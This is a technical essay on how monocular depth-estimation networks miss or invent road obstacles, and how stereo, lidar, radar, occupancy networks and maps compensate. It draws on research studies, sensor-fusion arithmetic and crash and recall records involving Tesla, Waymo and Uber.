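A constant scale error is easy to fix. On DIODE, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, Metric3D v2 overestimated distances by almost the same factor in every image, so multiplying its estimates by 0.68 would correct them. A manufacturer with one fixed camera could find such a factor once and keep using it. For most networks, however, the scale error varies with what is in the picture.

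Jiang and colleagues showed this with recordings from a robot arm that moved a camera along the same path twice, first past an empty table and then past the same table with objects on it. The two images in each of the 371 pairs had the same viewpoint and background. Adding the objects reduced the scale error of 10 of the 11 networks, and the average failure rate fell from 49% to 30%. Distance estimates for the background improved about as much as those for the whole scene, so the objects influenced the estimates for everything in view.

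This fits the idea that the networks now use the known sizes of familiar things, as DPT began to do, but it does not prove it, because the objects also added texture and edges to a bare scene. If the idea is right, the distance to an unfamiliar object on an empty road is hard to estimate, since neither the object nor its surroundings offer much of known size. But roads have lane markings and the camera is at a fixed height, so the effect could be much smaller there than on a table.

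Surface texture can also cause errors in depth estimates. In another set of recordings, all 11 networks underestimated the distance to flat boards covered with posters, although they got the shape of the boards right. The recordings with and without posters were separate, so this shows only a correlation between the posters and the error. Earlier researchers had designed printed patterns that change a network's depth estimates, which also indicates that surface markings alone can shift an estimated distance.

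A more direct way to find out which cues a network has learned is to examine its internal signals. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) froze 20 large vision networks and trained a small extra network on the signals of each to solve six tasks. These included finding the horizon, deciding which of two objects was larger in reality, and deciding whether a given shadow belonged to a given object. If the small network succeeds at a task, the signals must contain the information it needed.

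Depth Anything V2 had the best average score on the six *DepthCues* tasks, though no network was strong on all of them. Networks that did well on the tasks also tended to estimate depth well. The method has a serious limit here, because a network may contain information that it does not use to produce its depth map. Van Dijk and de Croon avoided this problem by changing the picture and measuring the output. *DepthCues* suggests that Depth Anything V2 could connect a fridge with its shadow, but it does not show whether the fridge would vanish from the depth map if the shadow were removed.

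### Bumps, poles and glass

In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) again changed one thing at a time. They generated 38 artificial scenes, each with a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus, and produced 13,693 variations by altering the lighting, the camera, the materials or the object itself. They compared the depth maps of nine networks, including Depth Anything V2, Metric3D V2, UniDepthV2 and Depth Pro.

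Changes in lighting had little effect, even with strong shadows. Changing the focal length and rotating the camera sideways were among the hardest tests, although neither alters the objects in the scene. On average, the error varied about three times as much with focal length as with lighting (0.55 against 0.18 on the study's instability measure). In one tilted picture of a fish, Depth Pro placed the middle of the body closest to the camera, although the head was closer. The sensitivity to sideways tilt found in 2019 therefore persists.

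In the result closest to the missing fridge, Nugent and colleagues added a bump to the surface of a desk. People can see the bump, but no ordinary desk has one. Depth Pro detected it but got its size slightly wrong, while UniDepthV2 produced a flat desk. As with MonoDepth's default road, UniDepthV2 filled in the surface that is usually there. This is a single hand-made example, but UniDepthV2 was one of the two most accurate networks in the study, so a good average score evidently does not rule out this kind of miss.

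The main scores are less useful for judging whether networks miss objects, because Nugent and colleagues rescaled and shifted each estimate to fit the object's true distances as well as possible before scoring it. The scores therefore measure how well a network captures the object's shape, and a network could place the whole object several metres too far away without getting a worse score.

Thin objects remain difficult for newer depth networks. *MapAnything* (2025) used such networks to locate traffic signs and road damage in street images. In one scene, Depth Pro showed the pole of a traffic light in fine detail, while UniDepth missed it. When Nugent and colleagues placed thin bars in front of a chair, Depth Anything V2 estimated that the seat was almost vertical.

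Some of these edge errors are tiny. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) audited eight networks on mostly indoor scenes and found that most of the strongest network's errors at object boundaries disappeared when they allowed a margin of two pixels. Two pixels hardly matter for a lorry, but with a focal length of 700 pixels they cover about 9 cm at a distance of 30 m, which is wider than many chains and poles. Ali and colleagues also warn that researchers often blame a depth error on something like a thin object or a reflective surface without testing that explanation.

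Transparent and reflective surfaces cause much larger errors. *MetricAnything* (2026) reports an average relative error of 28.2% on Booster, a collection of scenes with such surfaces, which was the lowest error among the networks it compared. The figure comes from the network's own developers. When a pane of glass is on the road, a depth network may estimate the distance to the glass or to whatever is behind it, and a car needs the distance to the glass.

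None of these studies reports a comparable number for road debris, and Nugent and colleagues used no driving scenes. *CARD* (2026), a dataset of difficult road surfaces, offers a suitable measure. It converts each depth map into heights above the road and scores the error in height. If a depth map shows flat road where there is a fridge, every point on the fridge gets a height of zero, so the error at each point equals its true height. The measure is meant for irregularities in the road itself, but it would work equally well for debris such as a ladder.

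These studies tested research networks, most of which anyone can download. None of the studies repeated the 2019 experiment on a current production car's software. A manufacturer may have done so privately, and its network could be better or worse than the ones tested here.

### Shadows, reflections and pictures

A network can also make the opposite error and mistake a mark on the road for an object, as MonoDepth did with a black triangle. The car may then brake unnecessarily.

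It is unclear whether current networks mistake shadows for obstacles. The strong shadows in Nugent and colleagues' scenes had little effect on the scores, but the scores covered only the object, not the empty ground beside it, so a false obstacle there would not have counted.

Reflections on a wet road have a geometry of their own. Light from a headlamp at height $q$ and distance $Z$ bounces off the road at a point nearer to the camera:

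$$Z_{\text{reflection}} = Z\,\frac{Y}{Y+q}$$

If the camera is 1.5 m above the road and an oncoming headlamp is 0.7 m high and 40 m away, the bright patch appears on the asphalt 27 m ahead. A network that treats the patch as the foot of an object would put an obstacle there, 13 m closer than the real car.

Older networks did badly in rain and at night. *Robust Monocular Depth Estimation under Challenging Conditions* (Gasperini, Morbitzer and colleagues, 2023) trained Monodepth2, a successor to MonoDepth, on clear daytime images from Boston and Singapore. The network estimated 85% of pixels to within a factor of 1.25 on clear days, 78% in rain and 52% at night. Adding rainy and night-time images to the training made it much worse, cutting the night figure to 11%. The training loss compares pixels between video frames, and moving reflections and noise spoil the comparison. Lidar labels don't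 solve this, because lidar returns false points in rain and the network learns to reproduce them.

To fix this, they turned daytime images into artificial night and rain scenes, and trained the network to produce the depth map that an earlier network had estimated from the original daytime picture. This raised the night-time figure to 71%. Hard images help only if the training signal for them is right, so collecting more pictures of unusual obstacles may not be enough to stop a network from missing them.

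Pictures of objects mislead even the newest networks. For *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements that look three-dimensional but lie on flat or gently curved surfaces. Every network they tested, including Depth Anything V2 and Depth Pro, gave these surfaces depth they do not have. In one road scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly produced a flat road from the full picture, but showed large obstacles when it received only the part around the markings. The surroundings had helped the network interpret the markings, and a lorry that blocks a car's view hides some of those surroundings.

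Nguyen and colleagues scored the false structure by how sharply the estimated surface bends. When they edited an illusion out of a picture, the score fell from about 861 to 54, so the measure responds to the illusion. But because it first rescales the depths in each region to a common range, it does not show how tall the false obstacle is or whether a car would brake for it.

The distance tests used *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025), a dataset of painted scenes, printed pictures and screens. The table gives the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, first for each network's metric output and then after its scale and shift are corrected using the true distances.

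| Network | Metric output | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, metric version | 48.75% | 93.70% |
| Metric3D | 48.97% | 94.80% |
| Depth Pro | 65.92% | 93.83% |

A car cannot make the correction, and without it a third to a half of the pixels were badly wrong. The right-hand column includes the correction, so on its own it makes pictures look nearly harmless. RAFT-Stereo, which uses two cameras, reached 99.18% with no correction, because the matching points of a flat picture shift between the two images exactly as points on a flat surface should.

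*ERA* (2026) compared the maps that an indoor robot built from real sensor depth with those it built from Depth Anything 3, whose average error was 9.9%. The estimated depth added obstacles that did not exist, mostly by smearing the edges of real ones. Of these false obstacles, 68% lay within 25 cm of a real one and fewer than 1% were more than a metre away. On a road, such smearing could make a parked van seem to stick out into the lane.

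Nguyen and colleagues also tried to remove the false structure by retraining a small part of Depth Anything V2. They added a penalty for any bending inside the regions they had marked as flat, and a second term to preserve the network's estimates elsewhere. The score for false structure fell by 94%, with little change in accuracy on ordinary images. Without the second term, the flattening spread beyond the marked regions and distorted real objects. They have not yet tested the retrained network on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, and the penalty might do harm when an obstacle is low. From a camera 1.5 m above the road, the top of a plank 5 cm high and 30 m away lines up with road 31 m away. The plank and a painting of a plank therefore differ by about 3% in estimated distance, and a penalty strong enough to flatten the painting could easily flatten the plank.

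## What else in the car can catch an obstacle that the depth estimate misses?

A safeguard prevents a crash only if it detects the obstacle while the car still has room to stop. A car travelling at speed $v$ that takes a time $t$ to react and then brakes at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 29 m/s (104 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², needs about 85 m to stop, 14.5 m before the brakes act and 70 m while braking. At that distance, an object half a metre high is only about 4 pixels tall in an image from a camera like KITTI's. The point where it touches the road is 14 pixels below the horizon, where a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by 6 m.

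Detecting an obstacle in time is much easier in town. At 50 km/h the car needs 23 m to stop, and at that distance the same object covers 16 pixels. On a fast road, a safeguard that works only at close range makes the crash less severe but doesn't prevent it. A car travelling at 104 km/h that first detects the obstacle 50 m ahead still hits it at about 73 km/h.

The table shows which of the four kinds of unusual obstacle each safeguard should catch, based on how the safeguard works and assuming the object is close enough to detect.

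| Safeguard | Should catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo | Unfamiliar shapes, objects without a shadow, most objects off the ground | Low-contrast objects, thin horizontal parts |
| Motion across frames | The same kinds as stereo, but late if they are straight ahead | Low-contrast objects, loads on a vehicle moving at the car's own speed |
| Cameras facing other ways | Nothing extra in the car's own lane | All four kinds |
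| Occupancy network | Objects of any kind that resemble its training data | Any kind that is rare in its training data |
| Lidar | All four kinds, if enough laser pulses hit them | Small or distant objects, glass, very dark surfaces |
| Radar | Large metal objects of any kind | Wood, foam and plastic, and stationary objects that its software filters out |
| Stored map | Nothing on its own | All four kinds |

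### Stereo, motion and extra cameras

Stereo software matches points between two images, so it needs neither a familiar shape nor a shadow. To register an obstacle, it has to distinguish the object from the road behind it. If the cameras are a height $Y$ above the road, the top of an object of height $q$ differs in disparity from the road behind it by

$$\Delta = \frac{fB}{Z}\cdot\frac{q}{Y}$$

With KITTI's focal length and two cameras half a metre apart and 1.65 m above the road, this difference is 3.6 pixels for a half-metre object at 30 m, but only 1.3 pixels at 85 m. For a plank 5 cm high, it is less than 0.4 pixels even at 30 m. A chain stretched across the road is hard to match for another reason. It runs in the same direction as the shift between the two images, so a stretch of it in one image matches neighbouring stretches in the other almost equally well.

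Stereo camera systems are also delicate. McCraith, Neumann and colleagues (2020) warn in *Monocular Depth Estimation with Self-supervised Instance Adaptation* that even a negligible collision can misalign the cameras, and that dirt on one lens can disable the whole system.

Motion reveals least about distance straight ahead, where a half-metre object grows only from 3.6 to 4.2 pixels as a car at 29 m/s approaches from 100 m to 85 m. Even so, extra frames can improve a depth estimate. Developers normally finish training a depth network before use, but McCraith and colleagues kept adjusting theirs on each new pair of images, which cut the average error on KITTI by about 25% across single-camera and stereo setups. Adjusting the whole network made the estimates much worse, so they left fixed the part that they say holds prior knowledge about types of object. They did not test whether the adjustment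 would recover an obstacle missing from the depth estimate, such as a fridge.

Additional cameras help less than you might expect from their number, because most face in different directions and their views overlap only at the edges. A second forward camera with a longer lens is more useful, because tripling the focal length turns those 4 pixels into about 13. But if the same network processes both images, it may make the same mistake on both.

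### How an occupancy network fills space

Occupancy networks look ideal for unusual objects, because a planning system only needs to know that something fills the space ahead. In *Occ3D*, Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe how such a network gets from flat images to a filled space:

1. An image network converts each camera picture into features, which are numbers that summarize the patterns around each point.
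2. The software divides the space around the car into small cubes called voxels and calculates where each voxel would appear in the images. The network then gathers the features found there into the voxel.
3. Further layers combine information from neighbouring voxels. To save computing time, the Occ3D network refines only the fifth of the voxels that it scores as most likely to be filled, so an obstacle with a low early score may never get a closer look.
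4. The network labels each voxel as free or occupied, and usually gives occupied voxels a class, such as vehicle or road.

The weak point is the second step. A voxel a distance $x$ to the side, at height $q$ and distance $Z$, appears at

$$u = u_0 + \frac{fx}{Z}, \qquad y = y_h + \frac{f(Y-q)}{Z}$$

where $u_0$ is the horizontal centre of the image. Many voxels share the same pixel, as the pasted dog's back did with the road behind it, and they all receive the same features. The network must then work out which one is filled, which is the same problem that MonoDepth got wrong.

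Some occupancy networks start from a separate depth estimate. In *ProOOD*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) say that their method relies critically on the quality of this estimate and that its errors can spread through the system. In their tests on unknown objects, the estimate came from a single image. If such an estimate shows flat road where a fridge stands, the occupancy network is a poor backup because it starts with the same error.

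### Where the training labels come from

A network can mark a voxel as occupied without classifying the object in it, but it still needs labeled examples to learn from. Tian and colleagues note that people cannot label occupancy from images alone, because images lack accurate depth, so the team used lidar. They combined the points from many scans, moving those on cars and pedestrians along with the boxes that human annotators had drawn around them. They then traced each laser pulse and labeled voxels as occupied if they reflected a pulse, free if a pulse passed through them, and unobserved otherwise.

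Unusual objects can be lost at several points in this process. A running animal usually has no bounding box, so combining its points over time leaves a blur, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. Low objects may be labelled as road. *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* (2024) describes a common practice of giving each voxel the most common class among its lidar points. In a voxel 0.4 m high, points on the surrounding asphalt may outnumber those on a thin plank.

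A later clean-up step could remove even larger objects. To trim shapes that lidar noise has enlarged, Tian and colleagues follow the line of sight from each pixel until they reach a voxel of the same class as the pixel, then mark everything in front of it as free. If a piece of debris is labeled "road" in the image, this step would delete it, and the network would be trained to treat that space as empty. This follows from the rule as they describe it, but they don't report how often it happens.

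The grid's range is also limited. In the Occ3D experiments, it extended 40 m ahead, less than half the stopping distance at 29 m/s. With the same delay and braking, a car that detects obstacles only within 40 m must drive at about 69 km/h or slower to stop in time.

### How well do occupancy networks handle rare objects?

The usual score for occupancy networks is intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that the prediction and the label both fill, divided by the volume that at least one of them fills. On Waymo's driving data, Tian and colleagues' network scored 28.09% for vehicles but only 6.26% for "general objects", the category for anything outside the named classes. Another network, BEVDet, scored 0.13% for general objects.

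These figures measure overlap, so they are not miss rates. If an object fills one voxel and the network fills the next one instead, the IoU is zero, although the car has detected something and would probably brake. The same distance error therefore lowers the IoU more for small objects than for large ones. Still, 0.13% is so low that BEVDet must have missed most of the volume of these objects or put it in the wrong place.

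Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, built what they describe as the first test of occupancy networks on unknown objects. They used an image generator to add 26 kinds of object to KITTI scenes and found that existing networks tend to assign them to known classes. This is often harmless for braking, because a car should stop for an armchair even if its network classifies the chair as a cyclist. The danger is that a network classifies the chair as road or leaves its voxels empty.

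The successor study, *ProOOD*, found cases where voxels were left empty even though an object was there. In one scene, the existing network SGN filled only a few scattered voxels where clothing lay. The new method rebuilt the clothing, but it failed to fill the voxels of some small objects and missed a distant one. It also gives every empty voxel the lowest anomaly score, so it can flag an object as unknown only if it has already detected that something is there.

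Even these tests may understate the problem. The generated objects exist only in the images, so the researchers used Depth Anything V2 to estimate which voxels each object should fill. If Depth Anything V2 had mistaken an object for flat road, the ground truth would have contained the same error. Human reviewers checked the images for quality and plausibility, but this would not necessarily reveal such a mistake.

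Like MonoDepth, occupancy networks can predict road by default. *OneOcc* (2025) reports that, in tests for walking robots, camera-based networks predicted large areas of road and pavement where there was wet vegetation. *DSOcc* (2025) describes a network that sometimes fills an unseen area beside the car with flat ground when the car turns a corner. *M²-Occ* (2026) reconstructed the features of a missing camera view from neighbouring cameras. This raised the IoU for road surface from 28.11% to 34.24%, but lowered it for pedestrians from 8.68% to 5.96% and for traffic cones from 7.40% to 5.47%.

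### Lidar measures the object, but software must keep it

Lidar supplies its own light, so a lack of shadows or low contrast matters little, and it can measure a hanging load as directly as one on the ground. Its main limitation for debris is the spacing of the laser beams. If neighbouring rows of beams are 0.2° apart, the gap between them is 30 cm at 85 m, so only one or two rows hit a half-metre object. At that spacing, a row is certain to hit the upright face of a plank 5 cm high only within about 14 m.

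Real measurements are similarly sparse. For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) drove a car with a 128-beam lidar past objects such as chairs, buckets and surfboards. Objects received fewer than 50 points on average. They labelled objects up to 150 m away but scored networks only within 50 m, because the main training data had no labels beyond that. Good scores on STU therefore don't show that a car can detect debris at 85 m.

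Software can also miss an obstacle that the lidar measured correctly. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which an ordinary lidar network classified the points from an armchair on a road as "road". A planning system that relies on those classes would miss the armchair, even though the lidar measured its position.

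One way to avoid this is to fit a surface to the ground and treat everything above it as an obstacle, without assigning classes. Nekrasov and colleagues warn that such methods are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. In *TriO* (2026), Sykora, Biswas and colleagues tested the idea on STU for the self-driving developer Waabi. A lidar version found 62.8% of the obstacles' labelled points. A version using depth and surface angles that Metric3D v2 estimated from camera images found 76.3%, and combining the two methods found 79.9%.

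So a depth network can catch obstacles that lidar software misses, and vice versa. The camera-based method caused more false alarms, though. Sykora and colleagues trained the same occupancy network on labels from each source, and each version found about 60% of the obstacle points. But average precision, which falls as false alarms increase, was 57.1% with the camera labels and 74.8% with the lidar labels. Combining the labels raised the share of points found to 71.3% and average precision to 81.6%. These are the developer's own results, and the tests used no radar.

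### Radar and the problem of stationary objects

Radar works in fog and darkness and has a long range. When Sykora and colleagues removed the radar input from their network, its score for vehicles more than 200 m away fell from 42.6 to 34.5. Debris is harder for radar to detect. A metal ladder reflects radio waves well, but a foam mattress or a dry plank reflects little, and McCraith and colleagues note that radar detects small or slow-moving objects poorly.

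Many radar systems also filter out stationary objects. For anything fixed to the ground at an angle $\theta$ from the direction of travel, the approach speed that radar measures is

$$v_r = v\cos\theta$$

A fridge in the lane, a drain cover and a bridge over the road all approach a car doing 29 m/s at almost exactly 29 m/s, so radar can't tell them apart by speed. A radar that measured height well could separate them, but simple car radars do this poorly. From 85 m away, a bridge 5 m above the road is only about 3° higher than the radar. To avoid braking for every bridge, the software ignores many echoes from stationary objects or waits for a camera to confirm them. The car misses the fridge if the software discards its echo along with the others.

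Both errors occur on real roads. Claims Journal (2021) reported that Tesla drivers had complained of "phantom braking", in which cars stopped abruptly under bridges. It also listed crashes into stationary police cars and fire engines, though filtering may not have caused them. Newer radars that measure height more finely should reduce the conflict.

### What a stored map can add

Some companies map roads before their cars drive there without a human driver. According to Contrary Research, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses these maps to complement its sensors, while Tesla says its software works without such maps.

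A map doesn't show obstacles that appeared after it was made, such as a fridge that fell off a lorry, but it can help the car interpret its other sensors. If the map gives the height of the road and the lidar detects something half a metre above it, the object is probably new. A map that includes bridges could also let the software ignore their radar echoes without ignoring every stationary object.

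But comparing the stored map with a faulty depth estimate doesn't help. If the estimate shows flat road where there is a fridge, it would match the stored map of the empty road, and this agreement could make the car more confident that the road is clear.

### When two sensors miss the same obstacle

Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1 unusual obstacle in 100. The chance that both miss the same one is

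$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{camera misses}) \times P(\text{lidar misses, given that the camera does})$$

If the camera system and the lidar system each miss 1% of obstacles, and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, cases. If the lidar system instead misses a tenth of the obstacles that the camera system misses, the rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Joint misses are then ten times as common, although the correlation between the two systems' misses is only about 0.09, which would be easy to overlook in a small test.

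Neither sensor has to affect the other for this to happen. Suppose one obstacle in ten is hard to detect because it is small, dark or far away, and each system misses a tenth of these and none of the easy ones. Each system then misses 1 in 100 obstacles overall. But all the misses fall among the hard obstacles, so the two systems both miss the same 1 in 1,000. A strip of black tyre at 85 m is hard for a camera to detect because of its low contrast, and hard for lidar because it is close to the ground and reflects little light.

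Shared software can also cause camera and lidar to miss the same obstacle. Their networks may learn from the same labels, and one network may combine both inputs before producing any output. If a camera-based occupancy network learned from lidar labels that omitted low debris, the car might still miss that debris after lidar is added.

The benefit also depends on how the car combines the results. If the car brakes when either system detects an obstacle, it misses only the obstacles that both systems miss. If it brakes only when both systems detect the obstacle, it fails to brake whenever either one misses, which in this example means almost 2 obstacles in 100. Adding a second sensor in this way causes more misses, although it reduces false alarms.

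In the STU results, the lidar method missed 37.2% of the obstacle points and the camera method missed 23.7%. If the misses had been independent and the combination had accepted a detection from either method, it would have missed about 9%, but it missed 20.1%. Part of the difference may come from points that are hard for both methods to detect, but part comes from the combination rule, which uses the camera result only where confidence in the lidar result is low.

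### The price of caution

A car could avoid most misses by braking at the slightest sign of an obstacle, but it would then often brake for nothing. Suppose its perception system processes 10 frames a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of them. That is 36 false alarms in the 36,000 frames it processes each hour. If the car meets a real obstacle once every 100 hours, it raises 3,600 false alarms for each real obstacle.

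Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring a detection to last for several frames. If errors in successive frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours. But a shadow or a patch of tar that causes a false alarm in one frame is likely to cause another in the next. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, three in a row occur about nine times an hour. Related errors therefore remove most of the apparent benefit, as they do with two sensors.

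This filtering also delays the response to real obstacles. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 s, which adds almost 6 m to the stopping distance at 29 m/s. If the network detects a distant object in only 70% of frames, and its errors are independent, it has only a 34% chance of detecting the object in all of the first three frames.

How cautious the car should be depends on the cost of each error. Let $c_s$ be the cost of an unnecessary stop, $c_m$ the cost of hitting a real obstacle and $p$ the probability that the obstacle is real. On average, braking is the better choice when

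$$p > \frac{c_s}{c_s+c_m}$$

If a collision is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, the car should brake when the probability that the obstacle is real exceeds about 1%. The threshold should be higher on a busy motorway, where a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash. The car can also slow down gently while it gathers more evidence, which is less harmful than an unnecessary full stop and shortens the distance it needs to stop if the obstacle is real.

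### Are cameras enough?

Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution. This is a reasonable argument that images contain enough information for driving, but it doesn't show that today's networks extract that information as well as people do.

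In 2024, Reza Hoseinnezhad, a researcher quoted in RMIT University's *Tesla under US road safety investigation ahead of 2026 fully driverless vehicles*, said that camera-based systems, unlike humans, struggle with unfamiliar hazards. He recommended using several types of sensor until camera systems can generalize fully. Networks have improved since then, and human drivers are not an especially high standard for handling debris. Nekrasov and colleagues cite an estimate that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014.

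Musk's second argument is that sensors can conflict. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in 2025, as Futurism reported, concluding that the ambiguity increases risk. False braking under bridges shows that an extra sensor can make a car worse if its software handles disagreements badly. But removing radar also removes a possible warning. If the camera shows flat road and the radar detects something solid, the disagreement may be the only sign that the camera is wrong. The software doesn't have to favor the same sensor every time. It can weigh the probability of an obstacle against the risks of braking.

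Camera-only cars have such conflicts as well. A depth map might show clear road while the occupancy network marks a voxel in the lane as occupied, and the developer has to decide how the car should respond.

In 2021 messages published by Electrek, Musk said that cameras alone were safer than cameras with Tesla's existing radar, but that "vision with high-res radar would be better than pure vision". His objection at the time was therefore to the quality of that radar rather than to every additional sensor. Some Tesla engineers opposed removing the radar, according to a Washington Post report relayed by InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. Former employees and others told the newspaper that crashes and near misses then increased, but the account gives no crash rates, so it is weak evidence of the size of any effect.

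The simplest argument for cameras is that they cost less than lidar. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported in 2021 that Musk rejected lidar largely because of its price, and Contrary Research puts Tesla's target price for its driverless Cybercab at $30,000. A cheaper car can reach more people, and if it drives better than they do, it could prevent more crashes than a safer car that few can afford. But whether it does drive better is disputed.

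Cheap sensors also allow a company to collect data from a very large fleet. Jalopnik reports that one US investigation covers about 3.2 million Teslas with the company's "Full Self-Driving" system. A fleet of that size will encounter ladders, mattresses and loose animals far more often than a few thousand test cars. Developers can add those images to the training data, but someone has to find them first. If the network mistakes a ladder for road and the driver steers round it smoothly, the recording may not be flagged as important. In the same investigation, Tesla told regulators that it could not identify all relevant crashes uniformly because of limits in its data and labelling.

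Companies that use several sensors argue that each one makes up for the others' weaknesses. Sykora and colleagues make this case for Waabi, citing lidar's accurate shapes, the camera's fine detail and radar's range in bad weather. Their tests also give Musk's argument limited support. Adding a camera to lidar and radar raised the network's score for vehicles beyond 200 m only from 42.2 to 42.6, and it increased the error in those vehicles' estimated motion from 3.64 to 4.01. Sykora and colleagues suspect that the camera added noise because the network used only a single image from it. In the same tests, though, leaving out radar did far more damage than including the camera.

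## What do crashes and recalls show about unusual obstacles?

A crash involves the whole car, including the planning software and, in some cars, a human driver, while a test of a single network or sensor covers only that part. Companies in the United States must report many crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving systems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. When they recall vehicles, they must also describe the defect. Outsiders can usually learn from these reports what a car hit, but seldom what its software had detected.

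A car's behaviour before a crash sometimes suggests whether it detected the obstacle. If a car stops for a barrier and then drives into it, it had probably detected something. If it never slows down, it may have missed the barrier, overestimated the distance to it or classified it as harmless.

| Object | Sensors | What went wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale trailer, 2016 (Tesla) | Camera, radar | Missed | Official crash investigation |
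| Pedestrian with a bicycle, 2018 (Uber) | Cameras, lidar, radar | Detected, wrong response | Official crash investigation |
| Vehicles ahead in poor visibility (Tesla) | Cameras | Missed, or detected and then lost | Regulator's interim findings |
| Utility pole, 2024 (Waymo) | Cameras, lidar, radar | Detected, wrong response | Company's recall report |
| Chains and gates, 2022–2024 (Waymo) | Cameras, lidar, radar | Faulty detection or wrong response | Company's recall report |
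| Flooded lane, 2026 (Waymo) | Cameras, lidar, radar | Detected, wrong response | Company's recall report |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 (Waymo) | Cameras, lidar, radar | Closure not recognized, or wrong response | Company's recall report |
| Metal chains, 2025 and 2026 (Tesla) | Cameras, no lidar | Unknown | Company's crash reports |
| Plastic bollards, 2026 (Tesla) | Cameras, no lidar | Probably detected, wrong response | Passenger's video |

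### Two early crashes

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, hit a truck's trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither he nor Autopilot had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, concluded in 2017 that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and did not do so. The system might have detected the same trailer on another day if low contrast was the cause, but better light might not have helped if the NTSB is right about the design.

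The NTSB's report on the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes the opposite problem. An Uber test car with cameras, lidar and radar killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The system first detected her 5.6 s before the impact, which at about 70 km/h is 109 m away. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay needs only 41 m to stop from that speed, so a better depth estimate would probably not have saved her. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions. As a result, it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

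### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras, in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, including one that killed someone and another that injured someone. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes the upgrade as a required step before the agency can seek a recall.

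The defect alleged in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) is that FSD may fail to detect that its view has deteriorated, and so fail to warn the driver in time. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. That is too late on a fast road, because a driver travelling at 29 m/s who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 114 m to stop. The alert therefore has to come almost 4 s before the car would reach the obstacle.

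Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA found that in each of them, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency doesn't say how many of these crashes there were or distinguish between the two errors. With either error, the planning software had no obstacle to brake for when the car needed to brake. Remembering detected vehicles for longer might help a system that loses track of them, but not one that never detected them.

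Tesla began developing an update to its visibility warnings on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When the agency upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

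Some of the questions NHTSA sent Tesla in July 2026 bear directly on distance estimation. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras. The title suggests someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the request does not describe the document's contents.

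The agency also asks about how Tesla describes FSD to the public. It quotes a post in which Tesla claims, based on its fleet's mileage, that "FSD can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare", and asks Tesla whether this matches what the system can do in testing and on the road. The crashes under investigation already count against the claim, because they involved conditions such as glare and fog, which are much more common than a fridge in the road.

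Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. Digital Trends, writing after a crash in October 2026, still described the investigation as under way, and its timeline listed no resulting recall.

### How much of this applies to unusual obstacles?

Fog and an unfamiliar object cause different problems for a camera. Fog removes information from the image. The contrast $C_0$ between an object and its background falls with distance $Z$ roughly as

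$$C = C_0\,e^{-3Z/V}$$

where $V$ is the visibility, here meaning the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 150 m, an object 40 m away keeps about 45% of its contrast, and one 85 m away keeps 18%. A network may miss even an ordinary car in such an image, because too little of the car is visible.

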